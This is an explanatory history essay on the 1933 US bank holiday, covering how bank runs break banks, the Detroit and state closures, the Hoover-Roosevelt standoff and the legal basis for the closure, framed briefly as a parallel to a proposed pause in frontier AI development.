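# The 1933 US bank holiday as a system-wide emergency pause

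## Bank runs and American banking before the closure

At 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March 1933, thirty-six hours after taking office, President Franklin D. Roosevelt ordered every bank in the United States to stop doing business. An official closure like this is called a bank holiday. For a week Americans could not withdraw, deposit or transfer money at a bank. Congress passed an emergency banking law on 9 March, and banks began to reopen in stages from 13 March, each under an official licence. By 15 March, banks with 90 percent of the country's banking resources were open again and deposits far exceeded withdrawals, according to *Bank Holiday of 1933* (Jabaily). By the end of the month, the public had brought back two-thirds of the currency it had hoarded since the panic began, according to *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009). American banks had refused to pay out cash in earlier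 panics, most recently in 1907, but the whole payments system had never stopped before.

The table below lists the main dates. The dates for the staged reopening come from Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer's *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (2023).

| Date (1933) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February | The governor of Michigan closes his state's banks, and a rush for cash spreads to other states |
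| 24 February | The governor of Maryland announces a holiday for the next day |
| 1 March | The head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York warns Washington that its gold has fallen below the legal minimum |
| 4 March | Roosevelt takes office; all twelve Federal Reserve Banks stay shut, and every state now has bank closures or limits on withdrawals |
| 6 March | The nationwide closure begins, planned to last four days |
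| 9 March | Congress passes the Emergency Banking Act; Roosevelt extends the closure |
| 12 March | Roosevelt explains the reopening in a radio address |
| 13 March | Licensed banks reopen in the twelve Reserve Bank cities |
| 14 March | Licensed banks reopen in some 250 more cities, those with a clearinghouse, where local banks settle the checks drawn on one another |
| 15 March | Licensed banks elsewhere start to reopen; the New York Stock Exchange resumes trading and the Dow Jones index stands 15.34 percent above its last close |

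An AI development pause would be a deliberate, temporary halt to training or releasing the most capable AI models across all developers. It became a live question in 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a pause, according to Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a slower pace and considers an outright stop infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A pause resembles the 1933 bank holiday mainly in its purpose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Digital Bank Holidays* (2024) describes a bank holiday as a way to gain time for other measures that restore confidence, and people who favour an AI pause also want time, for safety research and for public institutions to catch up. Some writers on AI already borrow from finance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*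 (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to block training runs past agreed safety thresholds, lists financial regulation and emergency mobilisation among its precedents. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, takes Roosevelt as a model, but for the industry self-regulation of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The bank holiday is a closer parallel to a pause than either, because the government stopped a whole industry at once, for a short time, and then had to restart it.

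### How a run breaks a bank

A bank lets its depositors withdraw on demand and lends out most of their money for months or years. It keeps only enough cash for ordinary business. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once because each fears the bank will run out of money.

Suppose a bank has 10 in cash and 90 in loans, and owes its depositors 90. The remaining 10 is capital, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The borrowers would repay every loan in full if the bank could wait.

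Now depositors ask for 40. The bank's cash covers the first 10. It has to sell loans quickly to raise the other 30, and buyers offer 75 cents on the dollar, so it sells loans with a face value of 40. It loses 10 on the sale, which is all the capital it had. It now holds 50 in loans against 50 in deposits. It could still pay everyone if nobody else withdrew money before those loans fell due.

But suppose depositors ask for 15 more. The bank has no cash left, so it sells another 20 in loans to raise 15. It then has 30 in loans against 35 in deposits, and will be 5 short even if every remaining borrower repays in full.

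| | Cash | Loans | Deposits | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| After depositors withdraw 40 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| After they withdraw 15 more | 0 | 30 | 35 | −5 |

A bank is illiquid when it lacks cash now but has assets worth more than its debts, and insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. The bank in the example went from illiquid to insolvent without a single borrower defaulting, because it was forced to sell assets at 75 cents on the dollar and lost $1 of capital for every $3 it raised.

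In the same example, it can be sensible to join a run even though the bank is sound. If all the depositors came on the first morning, the bank would have 10 in cash and could raise 67.5 by selling every loan, for a total of 77.5 against the 90 it owed. The people at the front of the line would be paid in full, and those holding the last 12.5 would get nothing. A depositor who thought the bank was sound but expected the others to panic would still do best to get there before them.

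If someone instead lends the bank 30 against the same 40 of loans, the bank pays the first wave of depositors without selling anything. It then owes 30 to the lender and 50 to depositors, still owns 90 in loans, and, ignoring interest, still has its capital of 10. A lender of last resort is an institution that stands ready to make such loans during a panic. If a cautious lender advances only 75 cents on each dollar of collateral, the bank can raise at most 77.5 in all, so the depositors at the back of the line must wait for their money until borrowers repay. They would eventually get it, whereas they would have lost it under forced sales.

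Bank runs could be slow. Francis Awalt, Acting Comptroller of the Currency (the federal official in charge of national banks) during the crisis, described one at the First National Bank of Detroit in his memoir, *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969). Depositors withdrew about $250 million over around two and a half years, and the bank had to sell nearly all its readily saleable assets to pay them.

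The example assumes that the bank's loans are good and that everyone can verify this. By 1933 nobody could be confident of that. Silber cites Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's observation that banks were carrying assets on their books at more than their market value, which overstated their capital. If the 90 of loans in the example would bring in only 75, even if the bank waited for repayment, it has 85 in assets against 90 in deposits and was insolvent before the run began. From the outside, it looks the same as a sound bank. The price of loans also depends on how many other banks are selling. If the price fell from 75 cents on the dollar to 60, even the sound bank would have to sell 50 of loans to raise 30, and would lose 20, twice its capital. A run in one town can therefore weaken banks in places where no run has begun.

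### Who supervised the banks, and who could lend to them

The United States had more than 18,000 commercial banks when the crisis broke, most of them small. According to Awalt's figures, the 1,772 banks outside the Federal Reserve System that failed in 1931 had $983 million in deposits, an average of about $555,000 each.

No single authority oversaw all American banks. National banks held federal charters, and the Comptroller's office examined them. State banks held charters from one of the forty-eight states. National banks had to join the Federal Reserve System, while state banks could choose whether to join; banks in the System were called member banks. According to Jaremski and colleagues, the Comptroller and the Federal Reserve were responsible for national banks and state member banks, and each state's banking authority was responsible for the rest. Sorting good banks from bad across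 the country would therefore have to involve dozens of offices with different rules and examination standards.

Congress had created the Federal Reserve in 1913 to keep panics from ending in a refusal to pay depositors. It consisted of a Board in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, each of which held its own gold reserve and made its own lending decisions. A member bank short of cash could borrow from its Reserve Bank against approved types of short-term business loans and receive the money in newly issued Federal Reserve notes. For the bank in the example, this would be the loan of 30 that makes the forced sale unnecessary. Reserve Banks lent this way only to member banks and only against approved loans, and each could issue only as many notes as its gold allowed.

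In 1932 the federal government created a second source of emergency loans, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), which lent to banks against collateral. According to Federal Reserve History, the RFC in effect served as the discount lending arm of the Federal Reserve Board in 1932 and 1933. But the historian Elmus Wicker, whom Silber quotes, concluded that neither the Federal Reserve nor the RFC was willing to take on the duties of a lender of last resort.

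Depositors had no federal insurance until 1 January 1934, and it then covered no more than $2,500 per account. In March 1933, depositors in a failed bank had to wait with its other creditors for whatever the liquidation brought in, so a rumour about a bank gave its customers reason to withdraw their money.

Many New York banks also held deposits for banks in other parts of the country. When an Iowa or Ohio bank needed cash for its own depositors, it would withdraw money from New York, so trouble in the interior reached the financial centre within days.

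### The gold behind the notes

In early 1933, anyone holding dollars, at home or abroad, could exchange them for gold. The law required each Reserve Bank to hold gold equal to at least 40 percent of the Federal Reserve notes it had issued, so a dollar of gold could support at most $2.50 in notes.

This made a panic difficult for a Reserve Bank in two ways. A Reserve Bank with 50 in gold and 100 in notes outstanding has a ratio of 50 percent, well above the legal minimum. If it issues 30 more in notes to supply frightened depositors with cash, the ratio falls to 50 over 130, or about 38 percent. If noteholders instead redeem 20 in notes for gold, it has 30 in gold against 80 in notes, again about 38 percent. If both happen, it has 30 against 110, or 27 percent. Issuing notes relieves a run on banks, but it lowers the same reserve ratio that a run on the dollar lowers by draining gold.

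Both happened together in February and March 1933. Currency in circulation, meaning notes and coin held outside the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, rose from an average of $5.36 billion in the six weeks to 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March. Economists treat such a rise as a measure of hoarding, since trade was not growing and people had no other reason to want a third more cash. Over roughly the same weeks the Federal Reserve lost $563 million in gold, according to the economist Barrie Wigmore, whose count Silber reports. If the whole increase in currency had been in Federal Reserve notes, the Federal Reserve would have needed about $750 million more gold to back them while it was losing gold.

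The strain was greatest in New York. According to Jabaily, George Harrison, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Washington on 1 March that the bank's reserve was already below the legal minimum. Jaremski and colleagues say it reached the minimum only on 3 March. Silber puts the ratio at 24 percent by 3 March, which leaves little doubt that the strain was severe by then, whichever date is right. The Federal Reserve Board had the power to suspend the requirement and considered doing so for thirty days. Harrison objected that a suspension would make a lower reserve legal but would not stop the gold outflow.

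### The failures of 1930 to 1932

By then the country had lived with bank failures for more than two years. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) counts 5,098 failures from 1930 through 1932, with 2,293 in 1931 and 1,453 in 1932, which leaves 1,352 for 1930. About 18,000 banks remained at the start of 1933. A series of regional panics began in the autumn of 1930. The crisis became national in the autumn of 1931, after Britain stopped redeeming its currency for gold that September and holders of dollars had reason to wonder whether the United States would do the same. About 500 American banks failed in the following month.

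Banks outside the Federal Reserve System failed disproportionately often. Awalt records 2,290 failures in 1931 (three fewer than the *Journal*), of which 1,772, or 77 percent, were nonmember banks. These were state-chartered banks, outside the Comptroller's authority and without the ordinary claim on a Reserve Bank that membership gave. In his annual report to Congress for 1932, Awalt called American banking a "fairweather" system and blamed mismanagement, too little capital and lax state regulation, along with changing economic and social conditions. His emphasis on the states deserves some caution because he was a federal supervisor writing about banks that mostly answered to other regulators, but the high share of failures among nonmember banks supports it.

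Bank failures levelled off in the fall of 1932. John Pole, the Comptroller, took this for recovery and told President Herbert Hoover that he no longer needed to delay his own resignation. Awalt became Acting Comptroller in September, and after the November election he saw conditions getting worse. He asked Senator Pat Harrison of Mississippi, whom he trusted, to explain the situation to the President-elect. Harrison did so, and Awalt "got no comfort from his report." In January 1933 the large Detroit banks were losing between $2.5 million and $3 million a week.

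## State closures and the failure to agree in Washington, February and March 1933

Two holding companies dominated banking in Detroit. The Detroit Bankers Company owned the First National Bank, which had already lost deposits in a long run. The Guardian Detroit Union Group owned the Guardian National Bank of Commerce, the Union Guardian Trust Company and banks in Flint, Grand Rapids, Battle Creek and Jackson. The car maker Henry Ford, his family and his company had invested so much in the Guardian group that people also called it the Ford group. On 6 February 1933 the group asked the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) for $50 million, but the RFC's board doubted that the group had enough collateral, according to Financial History (2023).

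### Henry Ford and the Detroit banks

The trust company was in the worst trouble. Awalt records that it owed its depositors $20.5 million and had already pledged assets to borrow about $15 million from the RFC. The assets it could still pledge had a face value of $6.3 million, and the RFC would lend no more than $5 million against them. The rest of the group could contribute assets to secure another $3.6 million, for a total of $8.6 million in cash to meet $20.5 million in deposits.

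The officials working on a rescue hoped to close most of this gap without new money, by persuading large depositors to subordinate their deposits, which meant agreeing to wait until the company had paid everyone else. The plan needed at least $9 million in subordinated deposits, including $7.5 million from the Ford Motor Company. It also needed about $4 million in new cash, part of which the officials expected the Fords to supply.

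On these figures the trust company was probably insolvent, not just short of cash. It owed its depositors and the RFC about $35.5 million. The RFC was willing to lend roughly 79 cents per dollar of face value on the remaining assets. If the RFC had made its earlier loan on similar terms, the assets behind that loan had a face value of about $19 million, and all the company's assets together about $25 million. Many of them would also have been hard to sell. A news report of 14 February, reproduced in *Union Guardian Trust Co. (Detroit, MI)*, cited the *Detroit Free Press* as saying that 72 percent of the company's assets were in Detroit real estate.

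Monday 13 February was a public holiday, so the banks were shut. At ten that morning Arthur Ballantine, Under Secretary of the Treasury, and Roy Chapin, Secretary of Commerce, met Ford and his son Edsel in Dearborn. Ford told them at once that he knew the plan and would not subordinate the $7.5 million. He had said a few weeks earlier that he might, but now said he had not fully understood what it involved. He added that if the trust company did not open on Tuesday, he would withdraw $25 million from the First National Bank that morning. Ballantine asked whether he had heard correctly, and Ford said he had.

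Ballantine warned that the Guardian banks would close, that the First National would be very hard to save, and that without it he did not see how any bank in Michigan could stay open. He said the state had nearly a million depositors and the trouble would probably spread to neighbouring states. Ford was unmoved. He suspected his competitors of being behind the plan, and he thought a crash had to come and might do some good by getting people back to work sooner. When Ford said the trust company was dead anyhow, Chapin replied that the corpse might spread disease over a very wide area.

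James Couzens, a Michigan senator and Ford's estranged former business partner, thought the same way. He had just told the *Detroit Free Press* that weak banks should go under and that the stronger ones should reopen after a general moratorium. Ford said Couzens was right for once in his life, according to American Banker's *Henry Ford, FDR and a Desperate Hour in Banking*. Roosevelt's government followed much the same sequence a month later.

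In Washington, officials of the RFC, the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller's office spent the day looking for an alternative. Awalt opposed closing Michigan's banks because he was sure a holiday there would spread. In the panic of 1907, banks had used clearinghouse certificates to settle with one another when cash was short. Awalt thought certificates would not work in 1933, because the 1907 panic had been a shortage of money, whereas now the soundness of the banks' assets was in doubt. He suggested a graded version, in which a bank might issue certificates worth 80 percent of its assets, or 60 percent if it was weaker, but there was no time to organise it.

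Couzens then telephoned Ford while Awalt and Jesse Jones of the RFC listened in. Ford repeated that he would withdraw his deposits. Awalt told the meeting that in that case he could not let Detroit's two large national banks open on Tuesday, because Ford would get his money out at the expense of the other depositors. At about 1 a.m. on 14 February, Governor William Comstock closed every bank in Michigan for eight days. He later extended the order until the national closure replaced it.

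Awalt wrote this account twenty-five years afterwards. Before it appeared in 1969, the editors showed the Detroit pages to Henry Ford II, Ford's grandson and the chairman of the Ford Motor Company. He thought them a significant addition to the record but disputed several details, mostly on the authority of a history of the company by Allan Nevins and Frank Ernest Hill:

- Edsel Ford was a director of the Guardian group, and not its chairman as Awalt had written.
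- The family and the company had already advanced $12 million to the group, and Edsel had at first agreed to subordinate the $7.5 million.
- The Fords had $32.5 million on deposit with the Guardian banks and $18 million with the Detroit Bankers group, where Awalt gave about $25 million for each.
- Couzens, who had a large fortune of his own, shared the blame. Nevins and Hill thought that either man could have met the crisis and that a clash of personalities prevented it.

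None of this affects the refusal or the threat, for which Awalt relied on a report that Ballantine and Chapin had signed. The smaller deposit figure also makes little difference. Detroit's banks were losing up to $3 million a week in January, so an $18 million withdrawal would have taken from one banking group in a morning at least as much as all the city's banks were losing in six weeks.

### From Michigan to every state

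Comstock closed Michigan's banks to stop a panic there, but Silber concludes that the closure started a panic in the rest of the country. It locked up money that people and banks in other states were counting on, and it showed other depositors that their own money might be locked up too.

Suppose an Ohio bank has 10 units of reserves, with 4 in its own vault, 3 at a Detroit bank and 3 at a Chicago bank. When Michigan closes its banks, the Ohio bank's usable reserves immediately fall to 7, although none of its own customers has withdrawn anything. A careful bank would then withdraw the 3 in Chicago before Illinois closes its banks too, and the Chicago bank would lose cash for reasons unrelated to its own condition. A manufacturer whose payroll money was stuck in Detroit also had reason to draw on its accounts elsewhere. In March, Time's *The Presidency Bottom* reported that Chicago's banks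 had lost $350 million in two weeks, much of it to banks in nearby areas where the trouble was already bad.

Depositors in other states could see that in Michigan, only people who had withdrawn their cash in time still had it. A governor's order closed sound and unsound banks alike, so even a customer who trusted his bank had reason to withdraw. George Selgin, writing for the Cato Institute and drawing on the historian Robert Lynn Fuller, argues that the public stayed mostly calm until the states began closing or restricting banks.

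Well-informed people took the same precautions. The day before Michigan's banks closed, President Hoover privately told an old friend to withdraw $10,000 in bills for emergencies, according to a book review published by History News Network. His secretary, Theodore Joslin, later admitted to Hoover that he had withdrawn money from a Washington bank, according to the National Archives' *Passing of an Era*.

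Some governors saw the danger of copying Michigan. On 17 February the office of Ohio's governor, George White, announced that the state had no reason to declare a holiday. Governor Paul McNutt of Indiana also denied that he was planning one, after rumours reached his state from Chicago. Maryland's governor, Albert Ritchie, did close his state's banks. After meeting bankers on the evening of 24 February, he said that he saw no justification for the recent withdrawals but that they had to stop, and that the bankers wanted a holiday the next day.

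Silber's weekly figures for currency in circulation show when the public rushed for cash.

| Week ending | Currency in circulation | Rise in the week | Closures during the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | $5.47 billion | $0.10 billion | |
| 15 February | $5.56 billion | $0.09 billion | Michigan, on the 14th |
| 22 February | $5.70 billion | $0.14 billion | Ohio's governor rules out a holiday |
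| 1 March | $6.43 billion | $0.73 billion | Maryland, on the 25th |
| 8 March | $7.25 billion | $0.82 billion | Closures or limits in every state by the 4th, and the national closure from the 6th |

Of the $1.78 billion rise between 8 February and 8 March, $1.55 billion came after 22 February. In the first full week after Michigan closed, the rise was only slightly larger than in the weeks before, so the Michigan holiday did not by itself set off a nationwide rush to withdraw cash. The rush came once other states started to follow, which fits Selgin's account. But fear that the dollar would be devalued against gold was growing during the same days, and these weekly totals cannot separate the two causes.

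Indiana had refused a holiday, but by 4 March about half its banks were limiting withdrawals to 5 percent of a deposit. McNutt still declined to declare a moratorium, arguing that a new state law already let banks limit withdrawals to as little as one-tenth of 1 percent of a deposit, or $1 out of $1,000.

Cases like Indiana's help explain why historians disagree about how many states had closed their banks. At the close of business on 4 March, the Associated Press listed banks as closed in 28 of 49 jurisdictions (including the District of Columbia), partly or mostly closed in 10, and open but restricting withdrawals in 11. Kennedy (1973), in *The Banking Crisis of 1933*, counts 34 states with moratoriums by that day. Allan Meltzer, a historian of the Federal Reserve, counts 35. Jabaily counts 37, but includes states that had only restricted withdrawals.

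The count of closed states depends on the date as well as the definition. Time counted 22 states and the District of Columbia on the morning of 3 March, and the journalist Jonathan Alter counts 32 states by that evening. At least two banks in New York City ignored their governor's holiday and stayed open, so even a "closed" state could have open banks. By any count, though, the states had shut or restricted most of the banking system before Roosevelt issued his proclamation.

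### Hoover's letter and Roosevelt's reply

State governors could not coordinate a national response, and the presidency was changing hands. Roosevelt had won the election on 8 November 1932 but could not take office until 4 March. On 18 February, four days after Michigan closed its banks, Hoover sent him a confidential letter, delivered by the Secret Service. Pepperdine's School of Public Policy reprints it in *Hoover - Roosevelt Exchanges*.

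Hoover wrote that the main difficulty was the state of the public mind. He asked Roosevelt, who had not yet taken office, to announce promptly that his government would not tamper with the currency or inflate it, that it would balance the budget even if this required more taxes, and that it would not exhaust its credit by issuing too many securities. He also wanted Roosevelt's party to stop Congress from publishing the RFC's loans, because depositors ran on the banks named.

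He argued that only Roosevelt could give these assurances, because only Roosevelt would be in a position to carry them out. He made the same point in a letter to Senator Simeon Fess on 21 February, where he also asked for limits on new projects so that bond issues would not endanger the government's finances. The State Historical Society of Iowa has published excerpts from the letter.

Roosevelt wrote an answer dated 20 February but did not send it to Hoover until 1 March. In a covering note, he said he was dismayed to find that his secretary had taken it for a draft. In the answer, he rejected Hoover's diagnosis. He thought the trouble was so deep-seated that it would spread whatever anyone announced. He wrote that very few financial institutions anywhere could pay off their deposits in full at current values, and that this was widely known.

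Hoover and Roosevelt disagreed about whether the banks were illiquid or insolvent. If the banks were basically sound and depositors were only frightened, a reassuring statement might have worked. If many banks really could not cover their deposits, a statement would at best have delayed the run. There was evidence for both views. The Union Guardian Trust Company in Detroit, which had a $12 million gap that no statement that the dollar was safe would have filled, was the kind of bank Roosevelt had in mind. But according to Selgin, all but one of the nine large banks of the New York Clearing House were in remarkably good condition, and such a statement might have helped them.

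Hoover wrote again on 28 February. He repeated his request for a declaration, but now mainly urged that the new Congress meet quickly after 4 March, because action might be essential within days. Roosevelt replied that he was inclined to agree about an early session and hoped to settle the date within a day or so. They still disagreed about who should close the banks in the meantime.

### The nights of 2 and 3 March

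The Federal Reserve was slow to support a national holiday. On 25 February the Federal Reserve Board (1933) wrote to Hoover that it did not wish to propose any further measures for the moment. It had backed only a resolution by Couzens that gave the Comptroller special powers over national banks, so that they could follow state restrictions. George Harrison of the New York Reserve Bank argued for a national holiday after his 1 March warning about gold. He opposed a holiday in New York alone because his bank would still have to pay gold to foreigners and the rest of the country could not do business without New York's banks. Leading New York bankers opposed it too, and told Governor Herbert Lehman that they would rather stay open and take a beating.

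On the evening of Thursday 2 March, Hoover asked the Federal Reserve Board whether he should use his emergency powers. If so, he wanted the Board to send him a proclamation to issue before the banks opened on Friday. He also asked it to reconsider a federal guarantee of deposits. The Board's minutes record a unanimous view that there should be a holiday on Friday, Saturday and Monday, with Congress meeting on Monday to pass a law by Tuesday. But Attorney General William Mitchell doubted the President's legal power to act and would not advise him to do so without the consent of the incoming administration.

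Awalt remembered the meeting somewhat differently. He recalled that two Board members, Adolph Miller and Charles Hamlin, thought limits on hoarding would make a holiday unnecessary, and that the proposed holiday was to cover 3, 4 and 5 March. The minutes are more reliable on the dates, since they were written at the time and 5 March was a Sunday. They may be less complete on the argument, because minutes that report a final view often omit the doubts raised before it.

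Negotiations that night took place by telephone, mostly between Ogden Mills, Hoover's Treasury Secretary, and William Woodin, whom Roosevelt had chosen to succeed him. Mills wanted a promise that the new administration would call Congress at once. Roosevelt suggested instead that Hoover close the banks until noon on Saturday, when the presidency would change hands and Roosevelt would take responsibility. Mills refused because he thought a holiday might be fatal without a guaranteed session of Congress to back it. At 2 a.m. he tried to telephone Hoover but learned that the President had gone to bed, and the meeting broke up.

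So the banks that were still open did business on Friday. A crowd filled the Bowery Savings Bank in Manhattan, the largest private savings bank in the world, and people were still at the doors when it closed at three. Time estimated that $500 million in currency drained from the Federal Reserve on Thursday and Friday. The directors of the New York Reserve Bank, which was also losing gold fast, asked the Federal Reserve Board to press Hoover for a national holiday.

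At four that afternoon Roosevelt made the customary pre-inauguration visit to the White House. He and Hoover called in Mills and Raymond Moley, one of Roosevelt's closest advisers, and talked for an hour and a half without agreeing on anything. According to Time, Roosevelt was willing for Hoover to proclaim a holiday, but Hoover was unwilling to do so. Hoover was prepared to ask Congress to guarantee half of all bank deposits, which Roosevelt would not agree to.

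Hoover telephoned Roosevelt twice more that night, according to *The Banking Crisis*, and Roosevelt answered that state governors were free to do as they wished. In a letter from the White House (1933) the next day, Hoover made a stronger claim, writing that at 11 p.m. the President-elect had told him he did not want a proclamation issued. The difference bears on who blocked the holiday. In Awalt's version, which lies between the two, Roosevelt would make no commitment of his own before noon on Saturday and thought Hoover already had the power to act. Hoover's wording may be accurate, but he was defending himself when he wrote it.

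Late that night, Eugene Meyer, the head of the Federal Reserve Board, sent Hoover a letter pressing him to act. It reached Hoover at half past one in the morning. He replied that the letter was "neither justified nor necessary", since the governors of New York and Illinois had been ready to close the banks in their states.

Governor Lehman of New York was willing to act only if a responsible authority in the state's largest city asked him to, and Governor Henry Horner of Illinois only if Lehman acted first. New York's large banks did not want to ask for a holiday they did not need. Officials from both administrations jointly tried to persuade the two governors, according to Financial History. Harrison dropped his opposition to a state holiday, and the Clearing House banks agreed to support one on condition that the record showed they had not sought it.

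Around midnight sixteen bankers left the New York Reserve Bank for Lehman's home, where Lehman declared a two-day holiday. A telephone call woke Horner in his Chicago hotel at 1:45, and he declared a holiday too as soon as he heard the news from New York. Officials in Washington still needed the other states with Reserve Banks to do the same. The governor of Iowa agreed at once. Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania was staying in Washington but did not answer his telephone or his door, so officials sent a fire engine to wake him at about five in the morning.

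### Who was responsible for the delay

The case for Hoover starts from his lack of credibility. When he wrote to Roosevelt he had two weeks left in office, and no promise he made about the dollar or the budget would have outlasted his term. History News Network's *When Herbert Hoover Ended the Great Depression* argues this case forcefully. It claims that, apart from secrecy for RFC loans, Hoover asked only for what Roosevelt and his party had promised in the campaign, and that the new administration stopped publishing those loans as soon as it took office. The article blames the crisis on the publication of the loans and on uncertainty about Roosevelt's plans for gold. It quotes Moley's judgment that Roosevelt either failed to see how serious things were or preferred to let them get worse and take all the credit for the rescue. Alter, who is generally sympathetic to Roosevelt, also found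 it hard to avoid concluding that he let the economy sink on purpose.

The historian Eric Rauchway blames Hoover, whom the subtitle of *Washington's winter war* (Rauchway, 2020) describes as a recalcitrant president who delayed America's recovery. According to Publishers Weekly's *Winter War*, Rauchway's book of the same name portrays Hoover as thinking about the long term and believing that the country's future depended on his own return to power. On this reading, Hoover wanted the assurances in order to head off the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform (Open Letters Review, *Winter War by Eric Rauchway*). Roosevelt also had no legal authority before noon on 4 March, so endorsing Hoover's policies would have made him share responsibility for decisions he could not control.

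The History News Network article concedes an important part of Rauchway's case, that Hoover's private correspondence later showed he had hoped to scare Roosevelt into cooperating and so into giving up his promises of change and experiment. Roosevelt did let the dollar fall during 1933. If he had promised in February not to tamper with the currency, he would have had to break his word or abandon the policy. His silence about gold is therefore easier to defend than his silence about everything else. He could have agreed to an early session of Congress on 20 February without giving up any part of his programme.

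The same article says that Roosevelt deliberately left Hoover's letter unanswered for eleven days, by which time more than thirty states had closed their banks. The delay did last eleven days, but the number of states looks too high, since two days later Time counted only 22. Roosevelt's covering note gives an innocent explanation for the delay, and there is no direct proof either way about his motive.

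Hoover's position is weakest on the holiday itself. By the night of 2 March the Federal Reserve Board and his own Treasury Secretary agreed that the banks had to close, and Roosevelt had offered to take over responsibility at noon on Saturday. Rauchway accuses Hoover of wanting the banks to stay open until the weak ones had collapsed. Selgin rejects this and points to Hoover's legal doubts, which were reasonable given Mitchell's advice. But to settle those doubts Hoover needed only some assurance that Congress would approve the closure afterwards, not a public endorsement from Roosevelt. Roosevelt could easily have given that assurance, and he did call Congress into session within two days of taking office.

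The refusal to agree on a proclamation probably did less harm than one might assume from the argument about it. The Board wanted the banks shut from Friday morning, and the states had closed or restricted nearly all of them by Saturday. The main loss therefore came on Friday, when the New York Reserve Bank alone paid out $150 million in currency. The earlier impasse over Hoover's letter may have done more harm, because $1.55 billion left the banks after 22 February. But that depends on whether a statement from Roosevelt would have calmed depositors, and he had a plausible reason to think it would not.

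### The officials who stayed

Relations were much better among the officials handling the crisis. Mills, Ballantine and James Douglas, an Assistant Secretary of the Treasury, stayed on after the inauguration to help Woodin, whose team had arrived without a plan of its own. On the morning of 4 March, before Roosevelt was sworn in, Mills called a meeting about how to reopen the banks. That afternoon he dictated an outline and sent it to Woodin's hotel. Its first step was a national proclamation that would close every bank in the country, putting them all on the same footing.

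On Sunday 5 March Woodin brought together officials of both administrations, members of Congress and a group of bankers. They agreed only to recommend a national holiday. The proclamation Roosevelt signed that night was a lightly edited version of one officials had drafted for Hoover. On Monday afternoon Awalt told Mills that the conference was making no progress, and Mills took a few people into his office to work out a definite plan. Adolf Berle, one of Roosevelt's advisers, sat in on the drafting, and they had one by 2:30 a.m. on Tuesday.

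Parts of the Emergency Banking Act were older still. For some time Awalt had kept locked in his office a draft law to stop a small minority of creditors or shareholders from blocking the reorganisation of a closed national bank. The Act included it in full. He also had a draft that let banks raise capital by selling preferred stock, shares that pay a fixed dividend ahead of ordinary ones. He credited that idea to Franklin Fort, a banker and former Republican congressman who had suggested it to Hoover in March 1932. The Act's drafters added a right for the RFC to buy the stock. Even the first draft of Roosevelt's radio address came from Ballantine, according to Selgin.

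Awalt had an interest in telling the story this way, since much of the credit went to him and his colleagues. But Moley, from Roosevelt's side, brought the memoir to its editors' attention, and he had already praised Awalt in a book of his own. The cooperation had limits. Parker Gilbert, a partner in the bank J. P. Morgan who had been helping Mills, soon found that nobody wanted a Morgan man in the room. Mills kept working in the background for a few more days, but before the banks reopened he told Awalt that he knew he was not wanted either.

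## The legal authority to close every bank, and how long it lasted

The proclamation that Roosevelt's officials took over from Hoover's had a weak legal basis, because no law plainly allowed a president to close the country's banks. Its drafters relied on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in October 1917 to keep American money and goods from helping Germany in the First World War.

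### The text of section 5(b)

Section 5(b) let the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" certain transactions by anyone in the United States, through licences or otherwise. It covered dealings in foreign exchange, the export or earmarking of gold, silver and currency, transfers of credit, and transfers of securities and property involving foreign countries. (Earmarking gold means setting it aside in a vault as the property of a particular owner, often a foreign central bank.) In 1918 Congress added the hoarding and melting of coin, bullion and currency.

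The United States was at peace in March 1933, so the lawyers had to ask whether the president's power under section 5(b) of the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act had outlived the First World War. There was a respectable argument that it had, because some parts of the Act applied only "during the present war", but section 5(b) had no such limit and covered dealings with any foreign country, enemy or not. Milton Elliott, the Federal Reserve Board's general counsel, wrote the section, and one of his former clerks claimed in 1966 that he had chosen the broad wording so that the power would survive the war. Congress barely discussed the clause in 1917. When it ended most wartime laws in 1921, it left the Act in force, partly to shield the new American chemical industry from German imports. Still, nobody had said publicly that the Act was meant for a peacetime banking crisis, and the Congressional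 Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) concludes that it seemed intended only for war.

Legal authority over ordinary domestic banking was harder to find. The 1917 text of the Act excluded credits for transactions "executed wholly within the United States", and President Woodrow Wilson repeated the exclusion in an order about the Treasury's powers under it. The exclusion applied, for example, when an Ohio shopkeeper paid an Ohio supplier by check.

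The best argument for a closure therefore relied on the word "hoarding". A bank teller cannot tell a hoarder from an employer who needs cash for wages, so a president with power to prohibit hoarding could argue that he had to stop all cash withdrawals. But that does not explain why banks also had to stop lending or transferring money between customers' accounts, since neither adds to anyone's hoard if nobody can withdraw cash.

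Despite its faults, section 5(b) applied to every bank, whether chartered by a state or the federal government. State governors had no such authority, and Selgin points out in an account for the Cato Institute that none of them could legally shut down the Federal Reserve.

### What the lawyers advised

According to Selgin, Hoover's advisers first considered using the Act in January 1932, to suspend or restrict the Federal Reserve's gold payments. That year Walter Wyatt, Elliott's successor as the Board's general counsel, wrote a memorandum arguing that section 5(b) also allowed the President to halt domestic transactions. By mid-February 1933, officials at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were urging Hoover to use it. He consulted Attorney General Mitchell and Senator Carter Glass of Virginia, who had steered the Federal Reserve Act through the House in 1913, and both had doubts.

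Mitchell shifted his position slightly on 2 March, after a long discussion with Wyatt and a Treasury lawyer. The Federal Reserve Board's minutes record him as saying that there was "sufficient color of authority", meaning a plausible legal basis, for the President to act if he felt the emergency justified it. But Mitchell also said the matter was "not free from doubt", which is why he wanted the incoming administration's consent. Awalt remembered him calling the authority "a mere shoe string". The two accounts are consistent, since Mitchell thought he could defend a closure in court but might well lose.

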